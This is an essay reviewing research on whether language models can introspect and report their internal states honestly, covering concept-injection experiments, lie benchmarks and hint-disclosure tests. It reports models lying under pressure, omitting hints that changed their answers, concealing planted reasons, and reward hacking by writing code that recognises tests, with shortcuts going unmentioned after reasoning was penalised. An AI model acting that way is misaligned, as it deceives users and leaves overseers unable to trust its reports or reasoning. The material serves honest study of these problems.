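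Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no intervention, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With three options, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report no intervention. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

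The test with two answers is weak evidence against introspection, because a prompt that tells a model it is obsessed with bread does, in a sense, plant a thought about bread, and the test offered no better answer.

The test with three answers is stronger, but the gaslight instruction was visible in the prompt, so a model could have recognised those trials by rereading it, without introspection. The models may therefore have failed partly because they didn't understand the choices, and Singh and colleagues found that the models were sensitive to the wording of the task.

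Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. A person with a song in their head knows which song it is, but may not know whether they heard it that morning or just remembered it. Still, the gaslight results establish that success in Lindsey's original design isn't enough to show that a model is monitoring its activations.

### Finding the altered word

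A model can't locate an injected concept in a text just by tending to say "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt containing ten labelled words. They injected a concept into the activations for one word, or injected nothing, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They took the answer from the scores for the first token, so the model couldn't get clues from its own reply.

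Gemma 3 12B picked the right word 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, averaged across six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. When there was no injection, Gemma and Qwen correctly answered "none" on nearly 90% of trials, and Llama on 63%. Llama's performance depended heavily on the labels, and it answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection when the labels were digits in a random order.

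These accuracies are higher than they would be for randomly chosen concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. But raised entropy can't easily explain them, since it would spread the answers over all ten labels. The models also weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance, because when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, the models found the right word less often than they would have by guessing.

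Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers of each model, they found sets of 32 heads that affect whether the model reports any position, and called them gate heads. When they replaced these heads' output with their output from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. When they put the heads' output from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported injections that hadn't happened.

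In a later layer, one or two "router heads" help select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different word, the models named that word more often than any other, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. Resetting the gate heads could suppress a report even when the router heads had found the position.

This resembles the separation Lederman and Mahowald found, except that the later step here identifies a place rather than a concept. It is also close to the circuit Sridharan says genuine introspection would require, one that detects an unusual pattern and passes that signal to the answer by a separate route.

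Whether the circuit amounts to introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues adopt Lindsey's criteria and say that detecting an internal change can meet them. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the gate heads represent the change as a change in the model's own state. The gate heads might respond to anything out of place, including an odd word in the text. In a control that counts against the simplest version of this explanation, the models rarely picked out the concept word when the researchers put it in the list and injected nothing.

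### What outsiders cannot test

In December 2026, Shiller reviewed a year of this research for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. Shiller also repeated published experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of their apparent success could be explained without introspection. Much of it could, and Shiller concludes that these other explanations generally weaken the case for introspection but do not settle the question.

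Shiller also examined how the results relate to models' tendency to deny that they have mental states. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts may deny an injected thought whether or not it detects one. Lindsey saw signs of this in some older Claude models, which were reluctant to take part. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better, but some of them often reported injected thoughts when there were none.

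Attempts to reproduce the effect have produced conflicting results, even on the same model. Lederman and Mahowald found substantial detection in Llama 3.1 405B, whereas *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports failing to reproduce Lindsey's result. Differences in scoring could explain some of the conflict, because a model that detects an injection but wrongly names the concept as "apple" fails by Lindsey's standard.

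According to Shiller, the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only the leading companies can examine. Injecting a concept requires access to a model's activations, which the companies don't give outsiders for their strongest models. Singh and colleagues, for example, couldn't run the gaslight test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Outsiders also can't check whether Claude would claim that another model had received an injection, or whether it could still name a concept if the injection stopped before it answered. The open models differ too much from one another for anyone to assume that Claude would behave like them.

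Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. They could start by running the controls that outsiders have used on open models. Most of these controls require only a new prompt or a change in when the injection stops.

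## Models that answer no while their activations carry a signal

If a model denies an injection, an experimenter who sees only its answers can't tell whether the model failed to notice the injection or noticed it and answered "no" anyway. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore looked inside an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for information about the injection that its answers left out.

### Reading an answer before the last layer

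The researchers injected one of nine concepts, such as "cats", "fear" or "truth", while the model processed a short, prewritten opening exchange. They then stopped the injection, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and started its reply with "The answer is". They recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes" rather than collecting replies. This probability averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model would nearly always deny detecting an injected thought.

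A network normally converts only its last layer's activations into scores for the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the final scores, the probabilities at that layer are

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

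where "norm" rescales the activations and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is a rough idea of what the model would answer if it skipped its remaining layers.

The researchers injected the concept at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen's 64 layers. The lens showed little effect on "yes" until about layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% under the most helpful prompt. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models showed a similar drop, and Lederman and Mahowald found one in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B on trials where those models had denied an injection.

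The lens can mislead because it applies the last layer's conversion to activations that may use a different format. A high score for "yes" at layer 60 therefore doesn't mean that the model reached an answer and then withdrew it, and the later drop doesn't mean that the information disappears. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered two smaller models at layer 16 and used a probe to tell these runs from sham ones. The probe made no errors at layers 20 and 24, or at layer 31 in the model that had that layer. If Qwen 32B is similar, the signal remains but its influence on "yes" fades.

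### A document that changed the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%.

Did the document just make Qwen readier to say "yes"? We can check by converting the probabilities into log-odds, which roughly measure how far the score for "yes" is above or below the score for "no". The effect of the injection was

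$$\ln\frac{0.003}{0.997}-\ln\frac{0.002}{0.998}\approx 0.4$$

without the document, and

$$\ln\frac{0.399}{0.601}-\ln\frac{0.008}{0.992}\approx 4.4$$

with it. If the document had only added a fixed amount to the score for "yes", the injection would have raised the probability from 0.8% to about 1.2%. These are averages over different concepts, so the calculation is rough, but the document evidently made the answer depend much more on whether there had been an injection.

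The document helped even when the researchers described the experiment inaccurately, telling Qwen that they had retrained its weights. Without any document, Qwen did no better than chance when asked about an injected thought, but was right 68% of the time when asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Adding meaningless Latin filler raised this to 84%. However, a model could answer the salience question just because the concept was affecting it, without detecting that anything had happened. The document also doesn't help every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because false positives rose to 97%.

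Injection hardly changed answers to factual questions, but this is weak evidence against a general push towards "yes" because of Sridharan's point about very confident answers. Injection moved answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Concept vectors moved answers about injection by 21.1 points on average, while random noise of the same size moved them by 0.24 points.

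### How much the model carried about the concept

The researchers also gave Qwen a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which number scored highest at layer 62. They measured the result in mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of nine concepts takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits.

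Without the document, Qwen's choice carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, equivalent to narrowing nine possibilities to about six. With the document, it carried 1.05 bits, equivalent to narrowing them to about four. Qwen favoured the right number 99.7% of the time when the injected concept was "programming" and 95.6% of the time when it was "truth", but less than 1% of the time for "cats" and "bread". It also often chose "programming" when the researchers had injected something else.

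Qwen's layers must have carried some information about the concept, because a tendency to say the word "truth" wouldn't produce the right number from a shuffled list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that the effects of steering may just have persisted. They claim only that the model can report specific interventions, not that it monitors its own states.

### How evidence overcomes a default "no"

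*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how another model, Gemma 3 27B, reaches its answer. The model detected about 38% of injections across 500 concepts and raised no false alarms in the main experiment, although labelling a trial "Trial 30" was enough to make it reliably report apples.

The team looked for features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude's arithmetic, and found two kinds that matter. The hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" are most common just after the layer where the injection happens. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as one for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others respond to things like exclamations. "Gates" are in later layers and promote the answer "no". They are most active when nothing has been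 injected, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

Suppose the gates take 10 points off the score for "yes", and each active carrier reduces that penalty by one. With three active carriers, the penalty is 7, which may be enough to keep the answer at "no" even though the activations contain evidence of an injection. With nine, the penalty is only 1, so the answer can be "yes".

To test this account, Macar and colleagues set the gates back to their values from a run without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their values from an injected run, the model claimed a detection on up to 25.1% of trials with no injection. The gates mattered less for naming the concept. When the researchers began the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates.

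Suppressing all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activity, but suppressing the few most important ones had little effect on detection. The circuit therefore only partly explains detection, through many weak signals that add up.

### The training stage at which the ability appears

Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't distinguish the two. Its main gate was also much weaker.

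To find which training stage matters, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. After training on example answers, the model still gave many false alarms and could not tell the trials apart. It could do so after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. False alarms then fell to about zero, and detection was moderate.

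When the team repeated this training stage, the model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. The gap was still 11.5 points without the safety data and 8.3 points with code data alone, but it nearly disappeared when the team randomly swapped the better and worse answers. Pairs of answers about code presumably don't teach a model to deny having thoughts, so the ability to say "no" at the right times doesn't seem to depend on learning that denial.

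Refusal training may still make denials more common. The researchers found the direction that separates Gemma's activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones, and removed it. At a weaker injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked without that direction, so they aren't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

### No access, a habit of denial or a high threshold

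A model may deny an injection because it has no usable information about it, because training taught it to deny inner states, or because it needs strong evidence before it says "yes". The last two overlap, since the trained habit could be the reason it needs such strong evidence.

Lack of access can't fully explain Qwen's denials, because the document made its answers more accurate without identifying which conversations contained an injection. Lack of access may explain other models' denials. Gemma never detected an injection of "irony", even though it wrote in one reply that it felt "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". The concept had affected the text, but nothing suggests that Gemma could have recognised it as an injection.

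A lower threshold should produce more hits and more false alarms without changing the model's ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one. One measure of that ability is $d'$, which Pounder and colleagues used to score imagined songs. After Macar's team removed the refusal direction, $d'$ was about 1.8. Its value before the removal depends on the true false-alarm rate at that stage, when the team observed no false alarms. If the true rate was 0.1%, $d'$ was already about 1.85, and a lower threshold can explain the whole improvement. If it was 1%, $d'$ was only about 1.1, and the model also became better at telling the trials apart. Running many more trials without an injection would show which explanation is right.

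If a trained habit causes the denials, they should depend on how the question is worded. Qwen's better answers about "salient" concepts fit this, though the other explanation already given could also account for them. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models denied having consciousness, feelings or preferences. Models that denied this at the start of a conversation tended to deny it again later, but less often if they had chosen to write about consciousness in between. DeTure attributes the denials to training, although counting them can't show what caused them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cites evidence that safety training also makes models less willing to attribute minds to animals and natural objects. If so, the habit applies to questions about minds in general and isn't the result of a model checking its own states.

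Changing how a model reaches its answer can separate these explanations more directly. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, gave Gemma an image, injected a concept and asked what it saw and whether it detected a thought. They then added a direction that makes the model more likely to report an injection, and compared three prompts.

| Prompt | Effect of adding the direction |
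|---|---|
| Question about the injection comes first | Correct reports rose from 0% to 38.7%, with one false alarm in 12 trials |
| Question about the image comes first | False alarms rose to 83%, with answers such as "apple" |
| Introduction adapted from Lindsey's experiment | "Yes" answers rose to 39%, but only 2.7% of reports were correct |

The same model can deny an injection for different reasons under different prompts. A report counted as correct only if it named the injected concept as a thought and not as something in the image. With the first prompt, Gemma had information that its answers left out. With the second, the direction mainly lowered the threshold for "yes". With Lindsey's introduction, Gemma's answers often described the injected object as part of the image, so its "no" to the question about thoughts was a mistake about where the concept came from.

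Researchers could test whether training created Qwen's denial by repeating Pearson-Vogel's experiment on the model as it was before assistant training. If the lens showed the same signal but no drop in the last layers, assistant training would probably be responsible for the drop. If the signal was missing too, the ability to detect injections would have come from assistant training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest this comparison but haven't made it.

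### How far the comparison with aphantasia goes

Michel and colleagues argue that people with aphantasia have images that never reach awareness. Qwen's behaviour is similar in that it denies an injection while its activations carry information about it. Qwen also shows the kind of mismatch they proposed looking for between reports that something is present and choices among alternatives. Under the prompt that produced the most informative choice among the nine concepts, at 1.66 bits, Qwen's yes-or-no answers were at chance. But the researchers who tested Qwen read that choice at layer 62, not from its replies, whereas people with blindsight make better-than-chance choices in their own responses.

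The two denials are also about different things. A person who says "I have no images" is describing an experience, and on Michel's account the description is true. The researchers asked Qwen about an event they had caused, so "no" was false whether or not the model experienced anything. Injecting a representation of a state into a model may not put the model in that state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) finds that models don't report injected pain, but discusses the possibility that the pain direction represents only the topic of pain. In that case, a model that denied being in pain might be right.

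Researchers can test a hidden signal in models in ways they can't in people. Pearson-Vogel's team knew which concept they had planted, and Macar's team could change the gates between the evidence and the answer. Researchers can't plant an image in an aphantasic person's visual cortex or switch off whatever leads that person to say they see nothing, so they have to infer from brain scans and test scores that there might be an image.

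### Training models to report their states

Researchers can also train models to report internal states directly, but the training may create a new skill instead of revealing one the models already had. For this reason, Singh and colleagues tested only models without such training.

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. For 100 concepts that weren't used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The vector was the same whether or not a concept had been injected, so it couldn't have supplied the answer by itself, and the rest of the network must already have responded differently to injected concepts. This is good evidence that the ability already existed, although with the vector added, the model relied less on its main gate and may have used other parts in a new way.

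*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of a new skill. The researchers trained small models to report signals such as how active an artificial neuron was at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially in later layers. The models were using other information that normally goes with the neuron's activity, so their reports were not grounded in the activity itself.

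Tang and colleagues corrected much of this by overwriting values during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new ones. The skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training. When they let ordinary training affect only how the model processed the question and not how it processed the text it was reporting on, its reports no longer followed overwritten values at all. They conclude that models can't read some of their own signals until training changes how they process the text.

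In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) tries to give models a new sense, analogous to people's sense of where their limbs are. Some models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Geiping trained such models to answer questions like "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the word 'cat'?" One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would almost always be wrong.

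Training also changes which experts the router picks, so Geiping took each correct answer from the same run in which the model was learning. Answers recorded earlier would have taught the model to guess from the words. Geiping also gave less weight to questions that could be answered from a simple table of words and their usual experts. The models learned to report their experts, their alternative next words and what a logit lens would show at a given layer, but not what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert.

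A harder test used cases in which two experts were almost tied, so tiny rounding differences could change the router's choice even though the text stayed the same. The main model usually named one of the two experts, but could only guess which one the router had picked. Its reports did better than chance after most deliberate changes to the routing, though not when Geiping replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore depend partly on the actual routing, but are too coarse to follow small changes in it.

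Such training would be more useful if it also improved reports that nobody can check. After learning to report their experts, Geiping's models did slightly better on questions about hypothetical text and less often claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch the user's head. Their scores for honesty and truthfulness hardly changed.

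## What a false self-report shows in an honesty test

A false self-report may be a lie, or the model may have no more accurate belief to report. Honesty tests usually distinguish the two by finding out what a model believes and then checking whether it says something else when it has a reason to. This works well for facts about the world, but less well for questions about the model itself.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

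*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs neutral questions with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to lie. For example, a model lies if it puts the 2020 US poverty rate at 11.4% whenever someone simply asks, but at 4% in a press statement it writes for a politician. A model that gives 4% in both cases is wrong but honest.

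To establish what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either. Another model identifies the position taken in each answer, and the final labels matched the researchers' own in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

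Lie rates for ten models from early 2025 or before ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more, so the benchmark measures more than knowledge.

Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of the role that had encouraged it to lie and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the labels, but GPT-4o could have answered by rereading its statement and noticing that it was false, without knowing of any intention to deceive. The benchmark builds that intention into its scenarios and doesn't check for it separately.

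### Why this is harder for questions about the model

If someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it will probably say it carried the 1, whether or not it is under pressure to lie. MASK's method would record this as Claude's belief and find no lie. That may be the right verdict, but the method treats consistent answers as evidence of belief, and a model could repeat an explanation it learned from people just as consistently. If the question were less familiar, such as whether Claude estimated the total separately, its answers might vary, and the method would then have no belief to compare with a suspected lie.

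Some MASK examples don't require asking the model what it believes. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), they give the model a fact privately and encourage it to tell the user something false. Lindsey's experiments similarly put a known concept into a model's activations. But while a model can read a fact in its prompt, it may have no way to read a concept in its activations. A model that denies the concept may therefore not know it is there.

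Researchers often use hints in these tests. The model can read the hint in its prompt, and the hint's effect shows in the answer. But the model can't tell from the prompt whether the hint changed its answer. To know that, it would have to know what it would have answered without the hint.

### Four causes of the same false answer

Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours answer C, and a model chooses C when it would otherwise have chosen B. When the user asks whether the professor's opinion made a difference, the model answers no.

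The model may lack the information to report whether the hint changed its answer. It processed only the version of the question with the hint, and it may have no internal state that distinguishes choosing C because of the professor from choosing C anyway. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were in a similar position when they denied that the order of the stockings had influenced them. Offering such a model a reward for the truth would at most encourage it to guess better.

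When a model gives a false self-report, its activations may still contain information about what influenced it, even though that information doesn't reach the answer. This happened when Qwen denied that concepts had been injected. A different prompt or further training might let the model use the information in its answer.

Or the model may have a stock reply. If training taught it to justify answers with facts about the subject, it may do so whether or not a hint affected it. We would then expect similar explanations in both cases, and they might change if the user worded the question differently.

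The last possibility is deliberate concealment, in which the model has usable information that the hint mattered but denies it to keep the user from finding out. Only this is a lie by the definition Ren and colleagues use. If concealment is the cause, denials should be more common when admitting the influence would have bad consequences than when it would be safe.

A stock reply can also change when the model is offered a reward, because the reward may prompt the model to look for a better answer. So the change shows that the model could have done better, but not that it had been hiding anything.

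### Whether a trained denial is dishonest

Many models deny having feelings, probably because of their training. If a model gives the same denial under neutral questioning, researchers can't elicit a belief that contradicts it, which is a good reason not to call it a lie. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, suggests that training, rather than an intention to deceive, also explains why some models mention a misleading hint in their reasoning but leave it out of their answer. A reward based only on the answer could teach a model to mention the hint where doing so helps it reason and omit it where it might look suspicious.

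But people learn to lie too, so a habit that came from training can still be dishonest. Suppose a company trains a receptionist to tell every caller that the manager is out. She is lying if she says this while she can see him at his desk. If she can't see into his office, the same training leads her to say the same words without knowing whether they are true.

One could also argue that the first receptionist is dishonest, because callers will assume she has checked. Like Claude with its invented cosine, she is arguably bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, and she can mislead a caller as badly as a liar can.

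The disagreement is partly about what "dishonest" means, but it is a factual question whether the model has usable information that contradicts its reply. Qwen denied having injected thoughts but could often tell that some concept was salient. This makes it somewhat like the receptionist who can see the manager, although noticing a concept is different from knowing that someone planted it. When a model says "I have no feelings", nobody knows whether it has information to the contrary, so we have no good basis for calling the statement a lie. The company that trained the model to say this whether or not it is true may still be misleading its users.

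### Whether models mention a hint that changed their answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether this reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

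Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each hint suggested a wrong answer, for instance by attributing it to a Stanford professor or a leaked answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The models switched answers this way 10,276 times. Some of these switches may have had other causes, because Young ran each version of a question only once and small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer.

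The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 74.8% of the time, far above the earlier 39%. Young gives several possible reasons for the increase, including more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint, the rate for hints from a professor was 53.9%. A method that counted almost any mention of the professor put it at 97.3%. A model can mention a hint without acknowledging its influence, for example by writing, "The professor says C, but I'll check for myself," and then rationalizing C.

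Models acknowledged the leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, more than any other hint. They least often acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). If they were mainly hiding misconduct, we might expect them to acknowledge the answer key least. However, the prompt with the leaked key also told the model to use it, which may have made models more likely to mention it.

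These figures are about reasoning that users may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, although it did so in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases.

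A person who reads only the answers would miss most of the evidence of influence. Leaving an influence out of an answer is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false statement, because nobody had asked the models what influenced them. By design, MASK excludes such omissions and counts only false statements. The search is also more likely to find matches in the reasoning, because it often runs to thousands of words and Young's list includes ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation".

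Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than misleading. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases, so the written steps often contributed to the answer. They also sampled many replies to the same question and calculated the probability that at least one would mention the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 replies when the hint came from a professor. It stayed below 50% for two other models, and extra replies made little difference for hints in hidden labels or visual marks.

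Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but it would happen in any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each reply has a 13% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89$$

A model that was trying to hide the hint and failed 13% of the time would give the same result. The extra replies show that the model can mention the hint, but not why it usually doesn't.

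A model's written reasoning can also fail to reveal that it is about to lie. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 27B's reasoning and predicted whether Gemma would recommend honesty or deception. The researchers had cut off any part that gave the decision away. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the honest cases but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Half the cases were of each kind, so about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct, compared with only about 67% of its predictions of honesty. Reasoning that looks deceptive is therefore a more reliable sign of what the model will recommend than reasoning that looks honest.

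### Asking why a name is missing

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a reason to leave out Einstein into the start of the model's reasoning. Some reasons were extreme, such as hating humans, and others were plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The researchers then asked the model directly why Einstein wasn't on the list.

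| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the expected name, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Kept the expected name, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the models included the expected name more than 99% of the time, so the planted reasons affected the lists. The models usually gave a different reason for leaving the name out, such as wanting scientists from a wider range of fields.

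The disclosure rates may be too low. The researchers seem to have asked the question after every run, including runs in which the model kept the name and had nothing to disclose. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in as many as 63% of the runs in which it left the name out. The researchers also required the model to present the reason as its own, so a model that correctly said "that thought wasn't mine" would have failed.

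The gap between the disclosure rates for extreme and plausible reasons is more informative than either rate alone. Both kinds of reason were in the same place in the reasoning, so missing information can't easily explain why Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones. It may have been avoiding an embarrassing admission, or training may have made hateful sentences unlikely whatever the question. Some disclosures of plausible reasons could also be lucky guesses. For Coca-Cola, the planted reason was unhealthy sugar consumption, which a model might suggest without having read it.

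Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations resembled patterns for sycophancy and dishonesty. The highest correlations among 50 questions were 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty. They would be better evidence of concealment if the model's truthful explanations produced much lower correlations.

### What happens when training penalises an admission

A model takes a shortcut, or reward hacks, when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

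*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while mentions of them in its reasoning became 61% less common. In a comparable run that shielded the reasoning from the penalty, such mentions remained about as common.

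If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty evidently didn't stop the model from taking shortcuts, and it made the reasoning a worse guide to them. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

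The model may have learned to conceal its shortcuts, or only to avoid certain words. Either way, someone who tested it only after training would see fewer admissions and could wrongly conclude that it took fewer shortcuts or knew less about them.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

In December 2025, OpenAI described training a model to write a separate confession after its answer, reporting whether it had broken any instructions or taken shortcuts. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has one less reason to conceal misconduct.

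The method needs a grader that can tell whether a confession is true. A grader can inspect code for a shortcut, but it can't check a model's claim that it "carried the 1" in a sum unless someone has traced the circuit that did the addition. If the grader rewards admissions it can't check, the model may learn to confess whether or not the confession is true.

Models sometimes make false confessions. In an experiment described in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate 14 others, each with a planted quirk, and then asked the imitators about their goals. How often the imitators confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A control model, trained to imitate a model without a planted quirk, also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched none of the planted quirks. The details of that confession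 depended largely on the question.

False admissions can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers started new conversations and asked models to find illogical steps in their own earlier reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions on which people had confirmed an error. The researchers took this as a sign that it knew it was being illogical. But it also raised 40 false alarms, and spotting an error later doesn't show that it knew about it at the time.

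### Comparing disclosure under pressure and under reward

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 questions with a hint, then reruns them without it and finds that the hint changed 400 answers and had no effect on the other 600. When the model expects a penalty for using hints, it reports being influenced in 100 of the 400 cases and in 12 of the 600. The tester then rewards accurate disclosure, including a "no" when the hint had no effect.

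If the model now admits 120 of the 400, the reward has made little difference and the test has shown little concealment. The model may not know about the other 280, although a model that didn't trust the offer would not admit them either. If it admits 360, it could have disclosed much more under pressure than it did, unless it is now admitting more often in general. The 600 unaffected answers help rule this out.

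The table shows one result with 120 admissions and three with 360. The last column gives $d'$, which here measures how well the model's admissions distinguish answers the hint changed from answers it didn't.

| Condition | Admissions when the hint changed the answer (of 400) | Admissions when it had no effect (of 600) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 100 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Reward, little change | 120 | 12 | 1.5 |
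| Reward, accurate admissions | 360 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Reward, many false admissions | 360 | 240 | 1.5 |
| Reward, nearly always admits | 360 | 540 | 0 |

If the model makes only 18 false admissions, its answers have become much more accurate, which is good evidence that it had withheld information under pressure. If it makes 240, its answers distinguish the two kinds of case hardly better than before. The model has mostly started admitting things on less evidence, as a cautious but honest speaker might. If it makes 540, its admissions carry no information.

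The result also depends on which unaffected answers the tester uses. If the model rejected the hint in all 600, it could score perfectly by admitting influence whenever its answer matches the hint. Anyone who saw the prompt and the answer could do the same. A harder control would use questions where the model chooses the suggested answer with or without the hint. To get these right, the model would need to know something about why it chose that answer.

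How the tester rewards the model also matters. Promising a reward in the prompt can only bring out what the model can already report. Training with a reward might teach it a new way to detect the influence of hints, in which case the extra 260 admissions wouldn't show that it had hidden anything earlier. The tester could check by looking at how quickly disclosure improves and whether it also improves for kinds of hint that weren't in the training.

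### Mistaking errors for lies and lies for errors

A company that treats a sincere mistake as a lie may try to train the mistake away. If Claude has no access to how it adds, punishing it for saying "I carried the 1" could teach it to say "I estimated the total" with just as little basis. The company might also stop trusting useful reports, because a model that can't describe its arithmetic may still accurately report that it used a leaked answer key.

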